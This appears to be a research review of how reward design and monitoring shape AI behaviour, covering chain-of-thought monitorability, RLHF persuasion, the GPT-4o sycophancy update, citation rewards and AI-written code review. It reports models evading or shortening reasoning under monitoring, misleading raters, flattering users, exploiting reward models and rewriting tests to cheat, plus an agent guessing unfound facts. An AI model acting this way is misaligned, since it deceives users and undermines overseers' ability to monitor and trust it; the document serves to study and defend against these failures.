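To measure the monitorability tax, OpenAI trained models of different sizes, with a hundredfold range in initial training compute, and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. A larger model does more computation for each word it writes, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI found that a small model reasoning for longer could perform as well as a large model reasoning briefly, and was easier to monitor.

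The small model needs more computing to match the large one. A developer could instead spend that computing on letting the large model reason for longer, which would make it slightly more capable but less monitorable than the small one. OpenAI uses "monitorability tax" for both the extra computing and the small loss of capability from choosing the small model. By Leike's measure, a small model that needed three times the computing to match the large one would have a tax of 200%.

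OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend. It also tested capability only on mathematics, science and programming, and didn't count the longer wait for an answer. But using the monitor to choose between a few finished systems has an advantage over adding a reward term, because it puts far less optimization pressure on the monitor than thousands of training steps do.

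Asking a model follow-up questions about its answer and giving the monitor the resulting reasoning also improved monitorability in OpenAI's tests. A developer could limit the extra computation by doing this only for suspicious outputs.

Roytburg and colleagues call the legibility measure described earlier "transfer utility". It is a weaker model's average accuracy when it continues from longer and longer portions of a reasoning trace. If the weaker model is right 20% of the time after a quarter of the trace, 50% after half, 80% after three-quarters and 90% at the end, the transfer utility is 60%.

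Their abstract states that traces from the best-performing models helped weaker models least. The full ranking is more mixed, because the third and fourth most accurate models, Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, ranked first and third for how much their traces helped. The negative correlation with accuracy barely changed when the researchers controlled for length (from −0.39 to −0.37). The ranking also stayed broadly similar when they used only the part of each trace before the correct answer first appeared, so traces don't score well just by giving the answer away early.

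High transfer utility has its own price. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 wrote long, repetitive traces, which cost more to produce and to read.

### What developers do now

OpenAI says that its training treats the reasoning as a private space, where a model isn't punished for what it writes. The monitor can still influence training indirectly. Baker and colleagues used its flags to find and repair flawed tasks during a major training run. They point out that this removes only the opportunities for cheating that the monitor can see, which may slightly favour less visible cheating.

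Several developers of open-weight models have trained on the reasoning directly. DeepSeek rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language. Its harmlessness reward model scored both the reasoning and the answer, while its helpfulness reward model scored only the answer. MiniMax trained M1's reasoning against a reward model that turned out to favour length, and had to keep recalibrating it as M1 exploited this. Alibaba removed guesswork and unintelligible text from the examples that taught Qwen3 to reason, but its account of the later stages doesn't make clear whether graders saw the reasoning. The one-language reward probably conflicts least with doing the task. A harmlessness reward on the reasoning is more concerning because it can penalise a model for revealing a harmful plan.

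Keeping graders away from the reasoning has not been enough to keep it monitorable at OpenAI. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models could do little to change their reasoning on request, and called this reassuring because a model that can't control its reasoning can't easily hide anything in it. Six months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and acknowledged in its safety overview that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card, which The Stack quotes, calls the decrease "substantial".

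Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports figures from the same system card showing that, on reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed instructions to change how it reasoned only 1.7% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for Astra. Astra also sometimes wrote much less reasoning when told that a monitor was reading it. In a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks, OpenAI reported about half as many serious misalignment flags for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may misbehave less, but to the extent that the flags rely on visible reasoning, a less monitorable model would also raise fewer of them.

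The release started a public argument among researchers who had agreed about the risk. Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had co-written a 2025 paper that asked developers to report changes of this kind.

In November, Pachocki and his colleagues (2026) tracked how well models perform without writing any reasoning, and how well they control the reasoning they do write, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* Better initial training and some changes in model design improved performance without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over written reasoning. Both measures are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but the researchers expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more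 capable. The next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, fits that forecast. It is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors in some tests, according to OpenAI's system card as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

None of these causes requires a reward on the reasoning, so setting λ to zero can't remove them. OpenAI now runs misalignment monitoring whenever outside users have Astra use tools, which it says takes significant computing power. It is also investigating monitors that read a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it works. These monitors would depend less on what the model writes down.

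## Human approval as the score: persuasion, citations and the GPT-4o update

Developers train most chatbots partly on human approval. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train the chatbot to give answers that score well on a reward model, which predicts how people would judge those answers.

The approval rate is the earlier measure of convincingness, pC + (1 − p)F, where p is the share of answers that are correct, and raters accept a share C of the correct answers and a share F of the wrong ones. It therefore combines performance, legibility and persuasion in one number, with weights that nobody chose. Suppose a model is right half the time, and raters accept 70% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Its approval rate is 55%. If it gets another 10 answers in 100 right, approval rises to 58%. If raters instead start accepting 50% of its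 wrong answers, approval rises to 60%. In this example, making wrong answers more convincing raises approval more than solving more problems does. The weight on F is 1 − p, so it is largest on the tasks where the model is wrong most often.

An evaluator can only reward what she believes the system did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. The paper proposes modelling what the evaluator believes, so that the developer can treat her approval as support for grasping the ball, regardless of what the hand did. The work is theoretical, and applying it would require a good model of the evaluator's beliefs.

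### More approval without more accuracy

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how approval and accuracy change under this kind of training. In the question-answering task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and could consult the passage. In the programming task, another model of the same size wrote solutions to algorithmic problems. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests.

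The researchers used two reward models for question answering. One imitated people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other imitated votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model. People in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded each program for passing the two easiest tests. This reward correlated with human verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

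| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong verdicts, before and after | False acceptance rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of outputs that were correct barely rose in any of the three cases. Carelessness doesn't explain the extra mistakes, because the readers used their full three minutes with both versions of the model, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. The researchers also calculated the false acceptance rate only on problems that both versions got wrong, so the two rates cover the same problems.

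Training on approval also made the programs harder to follow. The trained model's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. The students therefore relied more on running tests, and the programs often passed every test the students wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often.

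### A failed replication

The experiment became a standard example of a model learning to mislead people under ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that the training was ordinary. While trying to build on the original code, they noticed that their trained models gave the same answer, always A or always B, about 98% of the time.

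They traced this to missing information. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the training code cut them to 482. GPT-4o judged the shortened text insufficient to answer the question in 86% to 88% of cases. The reward models received none of the passage. Without the necessary information, a model can't learn to answer correctly and can only increase its reward by arguing more persuasively.

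Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, but gave both models the full passage, used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original setup, it had fallen slightly, from about 52% to 50%. When they removed the passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

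They tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. In programming, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming result.

Wen and colleagues reply in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They say that popular training software commonly cuts off long texts, and that they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because people with little time can't check a long source either. But their paper mentioned neither choice and presented the setup as standard practice.

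The two results may differ because of how much the rater could check. Training for approval made answers more accurate when the reward model could compare them with the passage, and more persuasive when it couldn't. Many real raters can't make that comparison, for example when they ask about a document they haven't read. The replication weakens the claim that RLHF misleads people by default, but it supports giving raters the evidence before using their approval as a score.

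Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Another experiment, in *Machine Bullshit* (2025), found the same pattern with different measures. RLHF raised the share of responses with the top satisfaction rating to more than 80%, up 48% from the original model. It also substantially increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements) on a set of marketplace conversations.

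### Citations that people like and citations that work

Citations are supposed to give readers the evidence they need to check an answer. In early 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang audited four search products that wrote answers with links to web pages (*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, 2023). Thirty-four trained annotators judged the answers to 1,450 queries, ranging from old Google searches to essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam.

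The audit measured citation recall and citation precision. Citation recall is the share of statements about the world whose citations fully support them, counting each sentence as one statement. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. A citation that supports only part of a statement counts towards precision if the statement's citations together fully support it but no single citation does. A product could raise recall by citing every page on the web after each sentence, but its precision would be very low.

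| Product | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| perplexity.ai | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 |

To combine the two measures, the researchers used their harmonic mean, called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

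Unlike an ordinary average, F1 stays low if either measure is low. YouChat's two figures average 37%, but its F1 is only 19%. The other three products each have an F1 of about 70%, although Bing Chat left more sentences without support than perplexity.ai did, and perplexity.ai attached more citations that didn't support their sentences.

Annotators rated the products with the least precise citations as the most useful. The correlation between precision and perceived usefulness was −0.96, but it can be reproduced from the four pairs of averages in the table, so it compares only four products, all with high usefulness ratings. The annotators rated usefulness before they checked any citations, so their ratings are close to a user's first impression. Checking took work, and the whole procedure took about four minutes for an answer with citations.

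Liu and colleagues suggest that copying explains the pattern. A sentence copied from a web page is almost certain to match that page, but it may not answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution. Its citations were accurate, but its answer was largely irrelevant. Across the four products, closer copying went with higher citation precision (a correlation of 0.80). A system can therefore raise its citation precision without helping the reader. Citation precision also doesn't measure truth, since an accurately cited page may be wrong.

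These figures describe products from early 2023, but a later study suggests that approval still doesn't reliably reward good citations. *Search Arena* (2025) collected more than 24,000 conversations with language models that search the web, and about 12,000 votes on which answer was better. The number of citations influenced the votes even when the cited pages didn't directly support the claims. A model trained on such votes could therefore score higher by adding links that users don't open.

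### Paying for supported citations

Developers can instead reward citations directly, using another language model to check them. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, did this for models that answer difficult questions by searching the web. Each question combines several clues, and a language model first splits it into separate facts that a complete answer would establish. A fact counts if the response names the people or things involved, the cited pages support it, and other supported facts connect it to the final answer. The citation score is the share of facts that pass. The whole reward is:

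R = (1 − α)A + αAE

A is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. E is the citation score divided by the highest citation score among the model's attempts at that question, and α is the weight on citations. Because A multiplies both terms, a wrong answer scores 0, however well the model documents it. At α = 0.3, a correct answer without evidence scores 0.7 and the best-documented correct answer scores 1.

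The researchers tried several weights on a 4-billion-parameter model. The averages below are calculated from the model's published scores on four sets of questions.

| Training | Weight on citations (α) | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 30.3% |
| Correct answers only | 0 | 28.7% |
| Citation reward for correct answers | 0.1 | 30.8% |
| Citation reward for correct answers | 0.3 | 36.6% |
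| Citation reward for correct answers | 0.5 | 32.4% |
| Citation reward for all answers | 0.3 | 27.1% |

A moderate citation reward raised accuracy by about eight percentage points over training for correct answers alone, so these results show no equivalent of the legibility tax. A model with 30 billion parameters gained six points. Accuracy probably rose because finding support for each fact also catches wrong answers. Under the correctness reward, the models searched less as training went on and often settled on an answer after checking only the last few clues. With the citation reward they kept searching more, which takes more computing time. Accuracy fell from 36.6% to 32.4% at the higher citation weight, which suggests that citations can still distract from the answer, although one result per weight isn't enough to locate the best value precisely.

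Removing the gate did more damage than choosing a poor weight. If all eight attempts at a question fail, the gate gives them all zero, and the model learns nothing from the comparison. Without the gate, the best-documented failure scores 0.3, which is above the group's average, so training makes similar failures more likely. This happens often early in training, when correct attempts are rare. Kirchner and colleagues' correctness gate worked badly in mathematics, but there the model's solutions also trained the verifier, whereas Zhang and colleagues leave their citation judge unchanged.

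The experiment also measured how rewarding only correctness affects citations. On questions that every version of the larger model answered correctly, the starting model cited 3.8 pages on average and established 4.5 of about 10 facts. After training for correct answers alone, these figures fell to 3.5 and 4.0. With the citation reward, they rose to 4.3 and 5.2. Nobody tested whether readers could check the answers faster, but the fall after correctness-only training matches the theory's prediction for a property that the score leaves out.

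The method needs questions with known answers and clues that a program can list in advance. Research reports have neither. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) covers reports of this kind and uses a weighted sum for its citation reward:

citation reward = 0.6 × average F1 + 0.4 × format score

This formula gives tidy formatting two-thirds as much weight as support from the source. The instructions to the judging model create another risk by describing a fully supported statement as almost identical to the cited text, which rewards the copying that made Bing Chat's answers precise but unhelpful.

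Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, tried to discourage copying while training a model with 8 billion parameters to write cited reports. The model earned a separate reward for good citations, but most of its score came from a list of criteria for each question. A judge gives each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1, and the total is:

score = sum of (weight × judgement) / sum of the positive weights

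During training, another language model compares the latest answers and writes new criteria. Some have negative weights and penalise tricks found in those answers, such as copying sources word for word to raise citation precision. To keep the list short, the researchers retain the criteria on which the answers differ most. This revises the proxy during training, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend.

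Reinforcement learning raised DR Tulu's average score on four sets of research questions from 53.9 to 65.6. Its score on the scientific literature set, which counts citations, rose from 72.3 to 88.3. Rewarding citations evidently didn't stop the answers from improving, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that reward.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

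OpenAI published two explanations. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller one, describes how the company trains ChatGPT with several reward signals. These signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow OpenAI's written principles for the model, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data.

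Each change in the GPT-4o update had looked beneficial by itself. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that together the changes weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI has not published the weights, so outsiders can't measure how much each change contributed.

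Added signals can outweigh the primary signal even if nobody lowers its weight. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, and the developer adds two signals that each favour the flattering answer by 0.12 after weighting. With only one of them added, the candid answer still scores 0.08 higher, so a developer who tested them separately would approve both. When both are added, the flattering answer scores 0.04 higher.

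Adding a term to a score changes every other term's share of the total, even if their weights stay the same. A floor, meaning a minimum the model must meet, would be less vulnerable to this because the algorithm can keep raising the floor's multiplier until the model meets it again. But a floor requires a measurement, and OpenAI's pre-release tests did not include one for sycophancy.

The tests OpenAI did run on the GPT-4o update were misleading. Its offline evaluations, which include mathematics, coding and chat, generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before release said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though some were more concerned about tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI released the model because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

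Afterwards, the company said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release. It would do this based on imperfect measurements or testers' impressions, even when user trials looked good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for users and promised to describe known limitations when it announced updates.

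OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is harder to measure, because a user may discover only months later that advice was bad. *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating what happens after an answer, so that raters can judge it with hindsight. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces sycophancy from the preference data, through a tilt in the reward, to the trained model's behaviour. It also offers diagnostics for auditing reward models and the collection of feedback.

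### The case for counting approval

Unlike OpenAI, Meta published the weights it gave to different rewards in training. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict when users of Meta's chatbot would give an answer a heart emoji. They then trained three versions of a language model, varying the weight on hearts while keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety the same.

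| Version | Weights on helpfulness, safety and hearts | Shares of the total weight | Change in hearts from users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 70%, 30%, 0% | – |
| Moderate | 0.7, 0.3, 0.1 | 64%, 27%, 9% | +9.7% |
| Aggressive | 0.7, 0.3, 0.3 | 54%, 23%, 23% | +28% |

Helpfulness and safety scores fell in both versions that rewarded hearts. Helpfulness fell further in the aggressive version, while safety fell by about the same amount in both. The researchers trained each objective on its own set of prompts, so the weights divided up the training effort instead of adding up scores for a single answer, but they diluted the other objectives in a similar way. Too much weight on hearts also taught the model to end conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

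Han and colleagues nevertheless make a good case for using such signals. Ordinary RLHF relies on paid experts who follow written guidelines, and their priorities may differ from those of the people who use the product. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, but hearts carry some information about whether people find the chatbot worth using. New users whose feedback had a 10-percentage-point higher share of hearts had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. Across 10 earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score also predicted changes in the rate of hearts, with a correlation of 0.95.

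Human approval can catch problems that written criteria miss. A user may find an answer cold, too long or irrelevant even when it meets every item on a checklist. DR Tulu's criteria have to keep changing because people seldom specify fully what they want from a long answer. In the GPT-4o case, the testers who gave the warning couldn't name a rule the model had broken. They were giving a kind of approval rating, but they knew OpenAI's principles well and had spent much more time examining the model than someone clicking a rating button.

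Approval may also be more useful for finding problems than as a training target. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a developer can investigate those answers without training the model to avoid them. Someone still has to read them, because people also react badly to correct answers. Han and colleagues found that their reward model sometimes penalised proper refusals, since users rarely respond to a refusal with a heart. Filtering such cases out of the data helped only marginally, and they relied on the separate safety reward to correct for the rest.

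## Code and agent work: passing the tests and being reviewable

Developers can check a program by running it, so they usually score AI-written code with automatic tests. A test runs part of the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Tests are easy to repeat, and a persuasive comment in the code can't change the outcome. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for programming, recommends tests as the main reward for fixing reported problems, because success depends on whether the fix works.

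The usual reward is 1 if the code passes every test and 0 otherwise, which gives no credit for a partly working fix. Rewarding the share of tests passed gives partial credit, but the score then depends on how many tests each feature has. If 99 tests cover behaviour that already worked and one covers the bug, a change that does nothing scores 99%. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, got better results than with either reward by giving more weight to the tests that fewer of the model's attempts pass. Tests can also reject good solutions, because programmers often write them to validate one specific change (OpenAI, *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations*).

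Better tests still wouldn't measure much of what a reviewer cares about, such as whether another programmer can follow the code, how easily she could change it later, whether it fits the rest of the program, and how long she needs to review it. A program that handles each tested input as a special case can pass every test and be impossible to maintain. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reviews 124 studies of ways to improve AI-written code, and only 15 measured a quality the method wasn't meant to improve. A method that makes code faster or more secure could therefore make it harder to read without anybody finding out.

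### What maintainers would accept

The maintainers of an open-source project decide which changes to merge into the main version of the program. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026) compares their standard with that of automatic tests. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 changes written by five AI models. The changes attempted to solve problems from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 real software issues. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

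The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. To correct for the maintainers' inconsistency, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a 34% acceptance rate would become a score of 50%. After the correction, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

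Some of the rejected changes worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke different parts of the program or didn't fix the reported problem. The gap reflects both poor readability and errors the tests missed. The mix varied between models. GPT-5 did substantially worse on code quality than Anthropic's models, and the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality, which test scores barely reflect.

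Human contributors can respond to feedback, but the models had only one attempt each. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may have changed. METR also found weak evidence that models were improving more slowly by the maintainers' standard, but the difference was no longer significant when METR compared only the leading models of their time.

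### When output doubles

A company can use a similarly narrow score for its programmers. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can review before it goes into the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

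| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines changed per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

Output rose to 2.09 times its earlier level, though AI may not account for all of the increase. When He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month, their main estimate was that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month and approved roughly twice as many without comment.

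He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%, which means the unmerged share rose by two-thirds. The fall doesn't appear to follow individual developers' adoption of AI. The merge rate is an acceptance rate and has the same weakness as convincingness, because it stays high if reviewers stop looking for faults.

Reverts, which undo earlier changes, are better evidence. Their share of all pull requests declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Both findings are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But developers revert a faulty change only if they notice the fault, and He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss undetected defects and code that will be hard to maintain.

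Review speed is just as ambiguous. At this company, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review than others of similar size by the same author. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that coding agents' changes merged faster on average than human ones, perhaps because they were simpler. Fast merging may also mean that nobody checked. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), most open-source pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without an explicit review.

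*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the share was typically 8 percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so it may reflect who uses AI most. Human comments per thousand lines also fell.

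### Rewarding fixes that look human

Training can put some of the missing properties back into the score without defining each one. In July 2026, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combined tests with a second model, called a discriminator, that learns to tell human-written work from the trained model's. If T is 1 when the code passes its tests and 0 when it doesn't, and D is the discriminator's estimated probability that a person wrote it, the reward is:

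R = T × D

The discriminator keeps learning during training, so any habit that distinguishes the model's work from human work soon lowers the model's score. It trains only on human work and on model outputs that pass the tests, so it cannot do well just by recognising failures. That shortcut may have spoiled the correctness-gated reward in the school mathematics experiment.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to repair programs submitted to programming competitions. When rewarded only for passing tests, it learned to rewrite programs from scratch, despite instructions not to. With the combined reward, its accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, about the same as with the test reward alone, and its edits were close in size to human ones. Training it to imitate human fixes, without a reward for passing tests, produced small edits but improved accuracy little.

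This evidence suggests that making smaller edits doesn't reduce the number of tests passed. But Damani and colleagues measured how much code changed, and didn't test whether reviewers found more mistakes or finished sooner. The value of resembling human work also depends on how good that work is, and people often write competition programs in a hurry, without intending anyone else to read them.

### Multiplying or adding

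In another task, the model had to combine a few numbers to reach a target, such as making 56 from 2, 29 and 54 (54 / 2 + 29). It returned two files, one with its solution and one with the test, so it could cheat by rewriting the test. The examples meant to show good behaviour came from another AI model, o4-mini, but a tenth of them also involved cheating.

Models trained on the test result alone cheated almost every time, even with a penalty for moving away from the behaviour learned from the examples. With the combined reward, cheating rose briefly early in training, then fell to about 1% as the discriminator apparently learned to recognise it. The share of puzzles the model solved without cheating rose from 20% to 60%.

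Damani and colleagues also tried adding T and D, which made little difference in bug fixing but substantially changed performance on the number puzzles. To see why, suppose honest attempts solve the puzzle 20% of the time and have a D of 0.5, while cheating always passes the test but has a D of 0.05 (both values of D are invented).

| Approach | Average reward when adding | Average reward when multiplying |
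|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.20 + 0.50 = 0.70 | 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10 |
| Cheating | 1.00 + 0.05 = 1.05 | 1.00 × 0.05 = 0.05 |

Adding the test and reviewability scores lets a guaranteed test pass make up for obvious cheating, so cheating scores higher on average until the model can solve more than 55% of the puzzles honestly. If the scores are multiplied, solving honestly scores higher once the model can solve more than 10%. A model that starts at 20% therefore learns to cheat when the scores are added and to solve puzzles when they are multiplied.

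Bug fixing offered no such easy way to pass. If a small fix has a D of 0.5, a complete rewrite has a D of 0.2, and both pass the tests, the small fix scores 0.3 more under either formula, so the incentive to make small edits is the same.

The drawback of multiplying is that a low discriminator score can nearly cancel the reward for a correct fix. A correct fix that looks unusual, with a D of 0.05, scores only 0.05, whereas adding would give it 1.05. This is reasonable when cheating is easy and the discriminator is accurate, but harder to justify when the best solution may be one that no person would have written. Unlike the weighted sums discussed earlier, a plain product has no weight that can be adjusted to reduce the discriminator's influence.

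### Rewarding small or readable changes directly

A developer can also reward small changes with a formula. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted bugs in the solutions to 400 programming problems, so they knew the smallest repair for each. Leading models, including GPT-5.5, often fixed the bug but rewrote much more code than necessary. Training on examples of small repairs taught models to handle only the kinds of bug they had seen. Reinforcement learning best balanced small edits with retained performance on new kinds of bug.

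The right size for an edit depends on the task, so *CROCODIL* (2026) compares each edit with the one a human developer made. It measures size as (characters changed + 1) × (lines changed + 1). If the developer changed 20 characters on one line and the model changes 100 characters across four, the sizes are 42 and 505, so the model's edit counts as about 12 times as large as the developer's. *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026) doesn't need a human edit. It penalises large edits only among correct repairs, and only once enough of the model's attempts at a problem succeed, so that the model learns to fix bugs before it learns to keep its edits small.

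GitHub had the opposite problem with its Copilot editing model. It wanted the model to make changes in several places when a task called for them. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports that the developers tried small bonuses for good edits with several parts and a small penalty for single edits. They abandoned these rules as too brittle and too easy to exploit, and left such trade-offs to a language model that judges each edit. This makes the score more flexible, but it no longer shows how much weight each quality gets.

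Readability is harder to reward than size. *Beyond Passing Tests*, which describes a system called REAL, reports that a model rewarded only for code quality wrote empty programs or only comments, which contain no faults to penalise. Adding a reward for correctness prevents this, but the review found no well-documented study that trained a model with a learned readability reward and then measured readability independently. It is therefore largely unknown how much making code more readable reduces the number of tests it passes.

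### People checking agents

Many agents produce something other than code. A computer-use agent, for example, operates a web browser to fill a shopping basket or compare prices. There is usually no test for the result, so the user has to check the agent's answer against its trace, a record of its steps with explanations and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied how well people do this with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent. Each of its three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

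In the first study, participants used the existing trace, which they found long and repetitive. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent had guessed a child's ticket price it couldn't find, and participants noticed only three of these guesses.

The second study compared three summaries of the trace. People caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The list took the longest to use, and the tasks differed between designs, so the ranking is tentative. People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

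For the third study, the researchers built the list into a new interface that linked each requirement to the evidence in the trace. Every participant judged four answers with the original interface and four with the new one, and half of the answers were wrong. The counts in the first two rows below are calculated from the published averages.

| Result | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
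| Correct answers accepted (of 24) | 22 | 24 |
| Incorrect answers accepted (of 24) | 11 | 11 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence (1 to 7) | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Average confidence when people missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, a difference of two verdicts out of 48, both on correct answers that people no longer rejected. People caught no more errors than before, but they were about 15% faster at catching them and more confident about the ones they missed.

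With so few participants, most of these differences could be due to chance, and even the rise in confidence about missed errors is only barely distinguishable from zero. They could also search the web and redo the task themselves, which may have hidden a real difference in accuracy. Still, the new interface could plausibly have raised confidence, because it showed a green tick beside each requirement the agent claimed to have met, including those it had not.

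A language model can do some of this checking, if it is reliable enough. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that two earlier automatic judges accepted at least 45% and 22% of failed attempts, while its own verifier accepted between 1% and 8%. The verifier gives one score for how well the agent carried out the steps and another for whether the user got what she wanted. An agent that finds the right product but is blocked by a login page can earn full marks on the first score and fail the second. Keeping the scores separate guards against the mistake that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw in people, who took a sensible process as proof of a correct answer.

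### Which measure of ease to use

A score that rewarded speed or confidence would have favoured the new interface, and one based on overall accuracy would have favoured it slightly, although people accepted just as many wrong answers with it. If checking is meant to stop errors, the main measure should be the false acceptance rate under a realistic time limit. The designer also needs to record how many correct outputs people reject.

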